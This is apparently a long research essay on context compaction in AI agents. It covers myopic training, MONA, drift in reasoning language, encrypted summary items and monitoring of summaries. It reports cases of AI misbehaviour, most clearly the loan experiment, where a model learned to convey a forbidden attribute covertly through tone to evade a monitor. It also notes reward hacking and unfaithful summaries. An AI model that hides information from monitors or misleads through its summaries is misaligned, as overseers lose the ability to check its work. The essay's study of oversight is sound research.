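The incentivized episode can therefore end at different points for different tokens of one run. In Glasseek, a search query's episode extends to the end of the task, while the summary written next has no incentivized episode. Jiang and colleagues combine two spans in RECAP, where the final reward covers the whole run and the distortion signal stops at the next compaction.

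The third position, that a compacted session is one episode to the extent that training credits earlier segments for later results, is therefore the most accurate of the three. It follows almost directly from defining an episode by return. The other two positions are each partly right, since the task continues after compaction and the model starts again from a short text, but neither fact determines what training encourages.

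After training, no return exists, and the question becomes which habits the model learned. OpenAI's announcement leaves this open for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max.

Compaction also lets an episode run longer than one context window. With up to three compactions, one attempt in CompactionRL could fill four windows. With enough compactions, the context window no longer limits how far ahead the model can be trained to look.

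### A terse summary and a thorough one

Suppose a session has two segments with one compaction between them. The agent can write a terse summary with no penalty, or a thorough one with a reward penalty of 0.1 for the extra time and tokens. The second segment earns a reward of 1 if the task succeeds, which happens with probability 0.4 after the terse summary and 0.8 after the thorough one. Whether training favors the terse or the thorough summary depends on how the trainer scores it.

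| Scoring | Terse summary | Thorough summary | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return crosses the compaction | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7 | Thorough |
| Each segment scored alone | 0 | −0.1 | Terse |
| Each segment scored alone, but an overseer adds 0.3 for the thorough summary at once | 0 | −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2 | Thorough |

When the trainer scores each segment alone, a fuller summary lowers the first segment's score by 0.1, while the benefit goes to the second. The model therefore learns to write the terse summary, even though this makes the session as a whole go worse. An overseer, meaning a person or a model that judges the summary as soon as it is written, can correct this without waiting for the second segment, provided it gives the fuller summary more than 0.1 in credit.

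Return can also cross in part. If the trainer credits the summary with a fraction *d* of the later reward, the thorough summary earns 0.8d − 0.1 and the terse one 0.4d, so the thorough one wins when *d* is above 0.25. With a discount of 0.9999 per token, *d* falls to 0.25 after about 14,000 further tokens. Beyond that distance, training would favor the terse summary although the later reward is formally part of the calculation. (The actual discount in CompactionRL is gentler for longer responses.)

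Unlike this example, the published methods *AutoCompact* and CompactionRL do not explicitly penalize long summaries, so the only drawback of a thorough summary for the agent is the space it takes up in its limited context. That may help explain why CompactionRL's summaries grew longer when the trainer included their tokens.

Instead of writing a thorough summary, the agent in the example could save its notes in a file for the same 0.1. A trainer who passes later reward back to the agent's actions but not to its summary tokens would encourage it to use the file. Scoring summaries separately while rewarding everything else for the final result would therefore leave the segments linked.

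### Hidden incentives

Some safety researchers want training to be myopic, meaning it should keep a model from optimizing beyond a set span. One reason, from Carlsmith, is that a model that cares only about the reward in its current episode has no motive to help with a plan that brings benefits only after the episode ends. If its episodes lasted a week and it could not take control of its reward for the next six months, it would gain nothing by preparing to do so. This argument is less reassuring when episodes are longer, and it depends on the trainer being right about where they end.

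Scoring each segment of a compacted session separately may not make training myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that this kind of rule can fail in a much simpler setting, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, and revealed if the learning algorithm would actually teach that behavior given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. In the two-segment example with separate scores, the incentive to write a thorough summary is present but should be hidden.

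In their test, an agent plays a game against its past self, cooperating or defecting in each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, just as a thorough summary hurts the current segment and helps the following one. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so a properly myopic agent should always defect.

A plain policy-gradient learner, which makes actions more likely when a good reward follows them, did learn to defect. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate ended up in better positions, scored higher and were copied more often. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common. Each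 agent still learned only from immediate reward.

Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so the benefit of its earlier choice raises the measured reward of the current one.

The same could happen with compaction, although nobody appears to have tested it. A model that writes a thorough summary at the end of one segment probably also began that segment with a thorough summary, which gave it an advantage. Some algorithms could credit the new summary with that advantage. Selection outside training could have a similar effect. For example, a developer might score each segment alone, train several versions of a model and release the one that finishes the most whole tasks. Min and colleagues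 did something comparable when they chose a summarization prompt by the number of tasks the agent solved. Carlsmith expects selection by researchers to be much weaker than the pressure from training itself, which seems right when they choose among a few versions, but less clearly so for an automated loop that selects thousands of times.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier investment. It reduced cooperation in the game to nearly its normal level, except in some small populations with frequent replacement, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. For compaction, the equivalent would be to start each segment from a summary and files left by another model, which would make Codex's phrase "another language model"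 literally true.

### Approval in place of results

An overseer who credits the thorough summary with 0.3 is using the idea behind MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behavior that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA trains it on two terms only:

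reward for step *i* = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later, so a model can learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

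Their loan experiment shows why this matters when a model writes text for its own later use. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to leave out the applicant's nationality when it rewrote an application, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. When the reward for the decision also trained the rewriting, the model learned to convey nationality through tone without triggering the monitor. It described a Welsh applicant as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an English applicant with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". The model's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

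With MONA, the model received the same feedback, but the reward for the decision did not reach the rewriting step. The model also avoided the monitor's penalties, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as high as possible without that information.

Compaction creates the same opportunity at a much larger scale. If return is credited across the compaction boundary, training rewards whatever in the summary makes later segments succeed, whether or not a reader would notice it or approve of it. The experiment does not show that this happens with compaction in practice. Its data gave the model a strong incentive to pass on one particular fact covertly, and ordinary coding tasks have no obvious equivalent incentive.

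The overseer's 0.3 stops return from crossing the boundary only if the overseer does not set it by trying out the summary. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by replacing the overseer's judgment with the result of a trial in which a fixed copy of the decision model read the rewritten application. Nationality reappeared in the rewritten applications because the model learned to write text that led the fixed copy to the desired decision. Jiang and colleagues' distortion signal in RECAP and Min and colleagues' count of blocked actions also depend on what an agent does after reading the summary, so by this standard they count as results rather than approval. They are useful for training better summaries but unsuitable for myopic training.

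An overseer that judges each summary as it is written could compare it with the full history, which the harness still has at that point. It could also reward the summary for keeping a rule such as "do not delete anything without asking", which training on task success does not do. But like the summarizer, the overseer has to guess what will matter later, and it will not reward a useful detail whose value it fails to foresee.

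Segment size is another obstacle. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that each step be no larger than what the overseer can judge accurately, since MONA does nothing against reward hacking inside a single step. A segment of 150,000 tokens with hundreds of tool calls is probably far too large, and a harness ends a segment when the context fills up, regardless of how much an overseer can check. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat and do not recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes developers can still find and correct by other means.

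### Planning, imitation and instructions

A good self-summary has two simpler explanations than that the model is looking after its future self. It seems to suggest such care because writing it takes effort now and benefits only the next segment.

A model can learn to write useful summaries by imitation. Its training text contains many project notes, bug reports and handover documents, and it can reproduce their form without any stake in what follows. Wu and colleagues' summarizer, which learned only by imitation, wrote useful summaries for an agent that ran on a different model. MONA rests on a similar observation, that language models trained only to predict the next token can produce coherent paragraphs.

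The other explanation is that the model is following the prompt. Codex's and Claude Code's prompts both include an instruction to list the remaining work, and a model that follows instructions well will do so even if nobody ever continues the task.

The evidence from training does not settle the matter either. Rewarding summaries for the final result improved CompactionRL's scores, so a return that crosses the compaction boundary can improve what a model writes. This does not show that the model plans deliberately, because a trained habit of including more detail would have the same effect. Conversely, a model whose trainers scored every segment alone might still care about later ones. Carlsmith notes that a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could still learn to want gold coins for all time, because both goals earn the same reward in training.

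Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to wrap up early near its context limit, which hints that some models treat the end of the context window as the end of the episode. A model that confidently expected to continue from its own summary would have little reason to hurry. But Sonnet 4.5 may equally have learned from its training data that long texts come to an end.

Experiments could separate these explanations better than the quality of the summaries can. A researcher could give a model the same prompt in two conditions, telling it in one that the work will continue and in the other that the session ends after the summary. A model that plans for later segments should put less into the summary when nobody will use it, while a model that is imitating would write much the same text both times. A difference would still be ambiguous, since the model may only have learned that final reports are shorter than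 handover notes.

More convincing evidence would be a summary that helps a later segment in a way that the prompt did not request and that is unlike ordinary notes. The rewritten loan applications are the closest example. The instructions told the model to remove nationality, few human summaries hide nationality in their tone, and the later decision benefited. Even this may not show planning by the model, because reinforcement learning made wording more likely when good decisions followed it, and that can happen without the model representing the later step as a goal.

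## How summaries for the model differ from notes for people

A compaction summary should let the model continue the work well, while a note for a person, such as a report to a supervisor, should let that person understand the work and make decisions about it.

| | Summary for the model | Note for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Usually the model that wrote it, without the history | Someone who did not follow the session and has little time |
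| Purpose | Carry on with the task | Understand the work and decide what happens next |
| Content | File names, commands, failed attempts, unfinished steps | Results, risks, costs, open questions |
| Test of quality | The next segment goes well, with little repeated work | The reader can explain the situation and choose sensibly |
| Who can check it | The harness or another model, against the history; users only if they can see the text | The reader, by asking questions or looking at the work |

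Prompts for model summaries and prompts for human notes specify different content. *Harness Handbook* (2026), a method for documenting agent harnesses, has the model write for "a curious OUTSIDER", explain why a file exists before how it works, and leave out implementation trivia. That reader doesn't need a line number, but an agent that has to edit the line in its next step does. Both kinds of text must make sense on their own, because neither reader has the session to consult. The SumOne prompt from Zhang and colleagues, which names another language model as the reader, requires exact names, dates, numbers and web addresses, but also a brief that is "readable without the conversation".

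A person reading a summary would sometimes catch a fault that the model does not act on. In one example from *AutoCompact*, a model that had learned to summarize only by imitation recorded an unresolved syntax error in its summary, then proposed finishing without further action. The code failed its evaluation with a syntax error. After reinforcement learning on task success, the model proposed in its summary of the same task to check the work before submitting it, and that run succeeded. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows that training on task success can also make summaries more coherent to a human reader.

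### One session, written twice

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A supervisor asks an agent to fix this without touching the production database or changing the public interface that other companies' programs use. The agent finds that when the connection to the payment company drops, the shop's program tries again and labels the second attempt as a new payment. It gives all attempts for one order the same label, called an idempotency key, so that the payment company can recognize a repeat. It then runs the tests, and one fails. At this point the harness compacts the context, and the model writes a handoff:

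> The task is to stop double charges when a payment request times out and the shop retries it. The user said not to touch the production database or change the public API. The double charges happened because `charge()` in `payments/retry.py`, line 88, made a new idempotency key on each retry. I fixed this with `make_key(order_id)`. I also tried a row lock on `orders`, but dropped it because it deadlocks in `test_parallel_checkout`. Running `pytest payments/` gives 41 passed and 1 failed (`test_refund_timeout`). The same test fails on `main`. The cause is unconfirmed but may be the container clock. The next steps are to check the clock, rerun the tests, remove `LOG_ALL=1` from `.env.test`, and commit to `fix/retry-key`.

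The agent also reports to its supervisor:

> Customers could be charged twice when our connection to the payment company dropped, because we treated each new attempt as a new payment. I have fixed this, but the fix is not live yet. One of our 42 tests still fails. It failed before my change too, and I don't know why. It covers refunds, so I would wait to release until we understand it. The logs suggest that three customers paid twice last week. I have not refunded them. Should I prepare the refunds, or will the finance team do it?

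The handoff leaves out the three customers, who don't affect the next step. It also leaves out why the bug matters and whether the failed test should delay the release. An agent could finish the task from this summary while the customers were still waiting for their money. If the supervisor then asked about them, the agent would have to search the logs again.

The report leaves out the file, the function, the abandoned row lock and the temporary logging setting. An agent that continued from it would have to find the right code again, might try the lock a second time, and could commit the logging setting by accident. The most dangerous omission for the agent could be the limits on the database and the interface, which the report leaves out because the supervisor set them and presumably remembers them.

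Neither text contains the test output, so either reader would have to rerun the tests to confirm the 41 passes. A person can ask the agent for its evidence, but after the compaction the agent may have only the handoff to answer from.

### Texts with both kinds of reader

The summary block that Claude writes in Anthropic's API is meant for the model, but developers can read it, log it, search it or show it to users. Claude Code users normally don't see the summary. In a session simulated in Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, the agent fixes a login bug and the user sees a 400-token report ("Fixed token rotation. Added regression test. All tests pass."). When the user later compacts the conversation, the terminal shows only that it was compacted. By the proportions in the simulation, the hidden summary would be about 1,700 tokens long, or 12% of the conversation it replaces. The agent therefore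 continues from a longer account of the session than the report the user saw, and the user has not read it.

People write project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md for the model to read. Teams share these files, so colleagues have to understand them too, and Anthropic recommends keeping each one under 200 lines. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of how coding agents use technical documents, found that agents use instruction files more than any other kind of documentation. Agents' own working notes accounted for 25.1% of their interactions with documentation, yet the usual review checklists and quality measures have no category for such notes. A colleague will probably correct a poorly worded instruction file, but people may never see a poor working note.

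Notes that the model keeps across sessions are closer to a self-summary. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of such a file, whichever limit comes first, at the start of each session. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent kept its memory in a folder of Markdown files, one of which opened with the advice to "put yourself in the mind of your future self reading this file". The study's designers expect readable memory to remain useful as context windows grow, because people can inspect and edit it. But that file's rules had the agent leave out dates and references to sessions. This keeps the notes short and general, but a person trying to find out when a mistaken belief entered them would want those details.

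People can read a note without noticing its effect. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what assistants do with a passing remark in an ordinary chat, such as a chat about organizing a garage. With three of five models, every set of notes written afterwards mentioned the subject of the remark (anxiety, numbers or forms). With the other two, 99% and 78% of the sets did. When the user had not made the remark, the rate was at most 5% for any model. The notes recorded a passing remark as a lasting trait. The effect on later answers is less clear. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek's model left out important information significantly more often, by 8 percentage points. The rise for Anthropic's Haiku was 4 points and of borderline significance. Gemini's omission rate rose from 16% to 27% even after an earlier chat that didn't contain the remark.

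Another approach is to write separate texts for the model and the user. Wong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Confucius Code Agent*, argue that many systems feed the model logs meant for people, which fill its context and distract it. When their agent edits a file, the user sees detailed updates, while the agent's memory receives a short record of the outcome without the list of changed lines. A second agent distills each session into Markdown notes for both people and agents, including failed attempts and the errors they caused, so that a later agent can look up a known fix. With GPT-5.2, the system solved 59.0% of the tasks in SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software repair tasks, compared with 56.0% for OpenAI's own harness. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much separating the texts helped.

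### A rule for displayed summaries

If users see one text and the agent continues from another, the displayed text could be wrong about what the agent will act on. A July 2026 proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for messages between coding agents and the programs people use them in, addresses this. Its drafter, benbrandt, points out that agents had no standard way to report a compaction, so they either did not report it or sent an ordinary chat message.

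Under the proposal, the agent reports when a compaction starts and how it ends, and the user's program marks that point in the conversation. The agent may also send the summary for display. The displayed text "should faithfully represent the retained summary" but leave out internal instructions. It is only a partial view of the new context, which may also contain developer instructions, old user messages or encrypted data. The agent should send no summary if it has no readable one, or if showing it could reveal something the user could not otherwise see.

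The proposal moved to a preview stage in September, and in October its contributors began preparing it for the stable version of the protocol, subject to approval by the core team. An adapter for Claude's agent already sends the new messages. Tests of how users' programs display them still had to be done.

The rule would forbid a reassuring paragraph that the agent wrote specially for the user. In the shop example, an agent would break the rule by showing the supervisor the report instead of the handoff, even though every sentence in the report is true. But the protocol has no way to check that the displayed text matches the retained text, so users depend on the agent's developer to follow the rule. The rule applies only to displayed summaries and does not require one, so an agent that sends only a notice of completion also complies.

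### OpenAI's encrypted item

OpenAI describes its compaction item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Customers can store the item and send it back but cannot read it.

OpenAI, by contrast, should be able to inspect the contents, because its servers have to decrypt the item before the model can use it. Whether an employee or a monitoring program does so depends on the company's policies and the customer's data agreement.

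The encryption also hides the form of the contents, which could be an ordinary English summary, shorthand, or numerical vectors from inside the model. *What to Keep, What to Forget* treats the choice between text and vectors as a major difference among compaction methods, because text works with other models and people can read it. OpenAI's descriptions are not technical specifications, and they suggest different answers. Bolin's phrase for the item, "latent understanding", suggests something other than text, but OpenAI's current instructions for forced compaction refer to the moment when the model "produces the summary", which sounds like text.

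The documentation suggests one reason for the design, which is that customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their data can hold the item themselves and still run long sessions. This explains why the item is passed back and forth but not why customers can't read it, since Anthropic's on-demand compaction works the same way with readable text. OpenAI more likely hides the contents because the item carries reasoning forward. It also encrypts its models' reasoning in other parts of its service, and a readable summary could expose some of that reasoning. This is an inference from the design, and OpenAI's compaction guide doesn't give this explanation.

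Developers discussed the drawbacks of encrypted compaction in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One called it a form of lock-in for anyone who discards the original conversation, since no other company's model can use the encrypted item. Anyone who keeps only the item also cannot read it to find out what the agent still remembers. One participant recommended compacting only the oldest turns, because developers cannot check the quality of the result. Another asked the model about information that remained only in the item and got a completely accurate answer, though this was a single informal test.

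OpenAI's documentation, as a participant quoted it in the thread, said that the compact endpoint kept all earlier user messages word for word and encrypted only the rest, which would have preserved any rules users had set. The current guide says only that the new context "can also include retained items from the previous window". A developer who wants to be sure that a rule such as "do not delete anything without asking" is still in force should check the returned context or add the rule again.

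The loss is greater for auditors. Salle and colleagues measured how often rules vanish by checking every summary for three specific rules. Dabirsiaghi read summaries to check whether they attributed planted approvals to the user. These researchers could not repeat their studies on encrypted items and would have to infer the contents from the agent's behavior. In its recommended automatic mode, UK AISI's Inspect framework uses the provider's own compaction by default where one is available. An evaluator who tests an OpenAI model this way could therefore have a log of everything the agent did before and after a compaction, but not the text carried over between them.

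### Drift in the language of reasoning

A summary in a readable format may still be hard for people to read, because training could change the language models use to write it. There is evidence of such changes in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several cases of language drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalizing the switching made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found unintelligible fragments in GPT-5's reasoning. In a 2025 study by Jose, frontier models did considerably worse without the illegible parts of their reasoning, which suggests that those parts were useful. Prose for users has changed too. People have begun to call Claude's style "Claudish"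 because of sentences such as "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the distance between what a model writes and what people would write:

drift(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would produce, π is the model's, and drift is how far π moves from P. The paper proves that if training rewards only the final answer, drift can grow without limit while the reward rises or stays the same. Under supervised training on worked examples, drift has a fixed upper limit because the model has to stay close to the examples. The paper also proves that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and concludes that developers cannot keep reasoning easy to monitor without losing some performance.

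That conclusion goes further than the proof, because the definition counts correct answers as drift. Suppose people get a kind of question right 90% of the time, and a model gets it wrong only once in a thousand. Even if every sentence of its reasoning is ordinary English, its drift is at least

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.001) ≈ 0.37

At one error in a million, the figure is about 1.06, and it grows without limit as errors become rarer. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model reasons as people do but reaches different answers, its words must have changed meaning. But a model could also reach this level by writing only the correct solutions that people write, and anyone could read those.

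Their experiments are more informative about readability. They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using either reinforcement learning on the final answer or supervised training on worked solutions. Three other small models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer it was leading to. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than supervised training did. It made almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems before training.

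Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift appears when a model has to discover new behavior to solve a task. When they retrained the same Llama or Gemma model with different random seeds, the resulting models were also worse at following one another, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction. The study used only one dataset, models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and no human readers.

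### What this could mean for summaries

Several methods for training models to write summaries reward a summary only through the agent's later success, so they don't directly train the model to write clearly for people. Because the model itself reads the summary, one written in private shorthand could still earn full reward.

Models can work from text that people struggle to read. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents as tightly as possible with abbreviations, symbols, emojis and words from several languages. The result, which they call BabelTele, was 14 to 22 times as surprising as the original text by the estimates of eight base models. On questions about ten long passages, university students did worse with BabelTele than with the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

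Models could also use text compressed by another company's model, with varying accuracy. On QuALITY, a test of questions about long documents, GPT-5.4 answered 94.4% correctly from the originals, 92.5% from its own BabelTele, 90.7% from Claude's and 70.6% from Kimi's. So if a different model can follow a summary, that is only weak evidence that a person could.

Zhu and colleagues asked models for these texts, so their work shows that models can write this way, not that training would lead them to. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether training through compaction makes summaries harder for people to read. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' CompactionRL. A judge rated its summaries slightly higher than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, for instance 3.53 out of 5 compared with 3.28 for recording the current state of the code. But the ratings measured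 accuracy, not clarity, and the judge was a language model, which may have been able to follow text that would puzzle a person.

Researchers could test this directly with few resources. They could take summaries from several stages of training, ask programmers questions about them, and check whether the programmers' accuracy fell as training progressed while the agent's success rose.

### Summaries that only look faithful

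A summary could also be in fluent English and still mislead readers about what the agent will do. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, tone revealed an applicant's nationality, which shows that training for later success can put hidden information into ordinary sentences.

Smaller mismatches can appear without any pressure to hide something. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) examined a model that reasons about a picture, names an object and draws a box around it. Training rewarded only the position of the box. After 500 training steps, the model drew correct boxes 1.4 percentage points more often, but the share of samples with a correct box and the wrong name rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. With 10,000 test samples, that increase is unlikely to be chance. The equivalent in compaction would be an agent that takes the right next step from a summary that gives the wrong reason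 for it.

Training on results doesn't ensure that the model uses its written reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that such training did not in general make the reasoning more important to the answer, or make it easier for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning. One explanation is that the models could solve many of the tasks without writing any reasoning. A compacted agent is less free to ignore its summary, because the history is gone and the facts it needs must come from the summary, the recent turns or its files. But a sentence such as "all requirements checked" could appear in every summary simply because it doesn't lower the score.

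Gaps are harder to spot than false statements. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning can be coherent line by line and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. "Fixed with `make_key(order_id)`" is enough for an agent that knows how payment systems work, but the shop's supervisor can't tell from it whether the fix is sound. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes a summary that gave plausible values for queries whose results the script had never saved. The summary's clarity made the error more misleading.

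### Why plain language may persist

Summaries will probably stay readable, at least for now, because models learn to write mainly from human text. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the original model, and their own Qwen result fits this. A model that already writes adequate handoff notes would therefore have little need for a new language to write them in.

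*Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a commercial system in which one model shortens job descriptions for a second model that matches jobs to searches. The engineers trained the first model by rewarding it for helping the second and penalizing length, without giving it any example summaries. It still learned to write well-formed text, and it tended to write in English even when the original was in another language. The engineers think this may be because the second model had learned from complete descriptions, all of them in English.

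That explanation also shows a limit of the comparison with compaction. The second model did not change during training, so the summarizer had to use language that it already understood. In CompactionRL, the same model writes and reads the summaries, so the two skills could in principle drift together toward a private code. SumOne is closer to the job-search system because it trains with a fixed reader, and its summaries also worked well for agents from several companies. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.3 solved 66% of tasks with SumOne's summaries, compared with 61% with its own, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 55% rather than 52%. Training with a fixed, separate reader therefore seems like a sensible way to guard against private codes, although BabelTele suggests that it would not rule out dense shorthand that many models share.

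The gain from abandoning plain language may also be small. In Zhu and colleagues' test on LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 62.5% of questions correctly from BabelTele, 61.1% from an ordinary summary of about the same length, and 64.8% from the full text. Compaction summaries are already short compared with the context window, and most published training methods don't penalize their length. The gain could be larger under a strict length limit.

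Some shorthand in a summary would do no harm. *SemanticZip* (2026) compresses a travel request into codes such as LIS for Lisbon and 4d for four days, which both people and models can expand. Engineers' notes to one another are often just as terse. The concern is codes that a colleague could not expand, and developers could check for these by having people read a sample of summaries from time to time.

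### Monitoring

OpenAI's findings on its recent model give some reason to start such checks early. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the chain of thought compared with earlier models. OpenAI adds in its safety overview that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and in its alignment tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These findings concern the chain of thought, and summaries could be easier or harder to monitor because they have a different purpose and often a fixed format.

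Changes in model design could also make reasoning opaque. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, and that several safety experts were concerned less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies going further, until models reasoned in steps no person could see. If reasoning moved out of text altogether, a readable compaction summary would become more valuable to monitors, because it would be one of the few places where the model still had to put its understanding of the task into words. Monitors would lose this too if compaction produced vectors instead of text.

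A developer can run a monitor on each readable summary before the agent resumes and compare it with the history the harness is about to remove. Only the provider can do this for encrypted items. OpenAI could check the contents and tell the customer whether a particular rule was still there, without revealing the rest.

A monitor could test whether a summary carries more than its plain meaning by having a second model rewrite it in simple words, confirming that the facts are unchanged, and running the agent several times from each version. If the agent behaved differently with the rewritten summary, the original wording must have carried something that the plain version did not. The difference might be harmless, such as a file path in a more convenient place, but the monitor would know which summaries to examine more closely.
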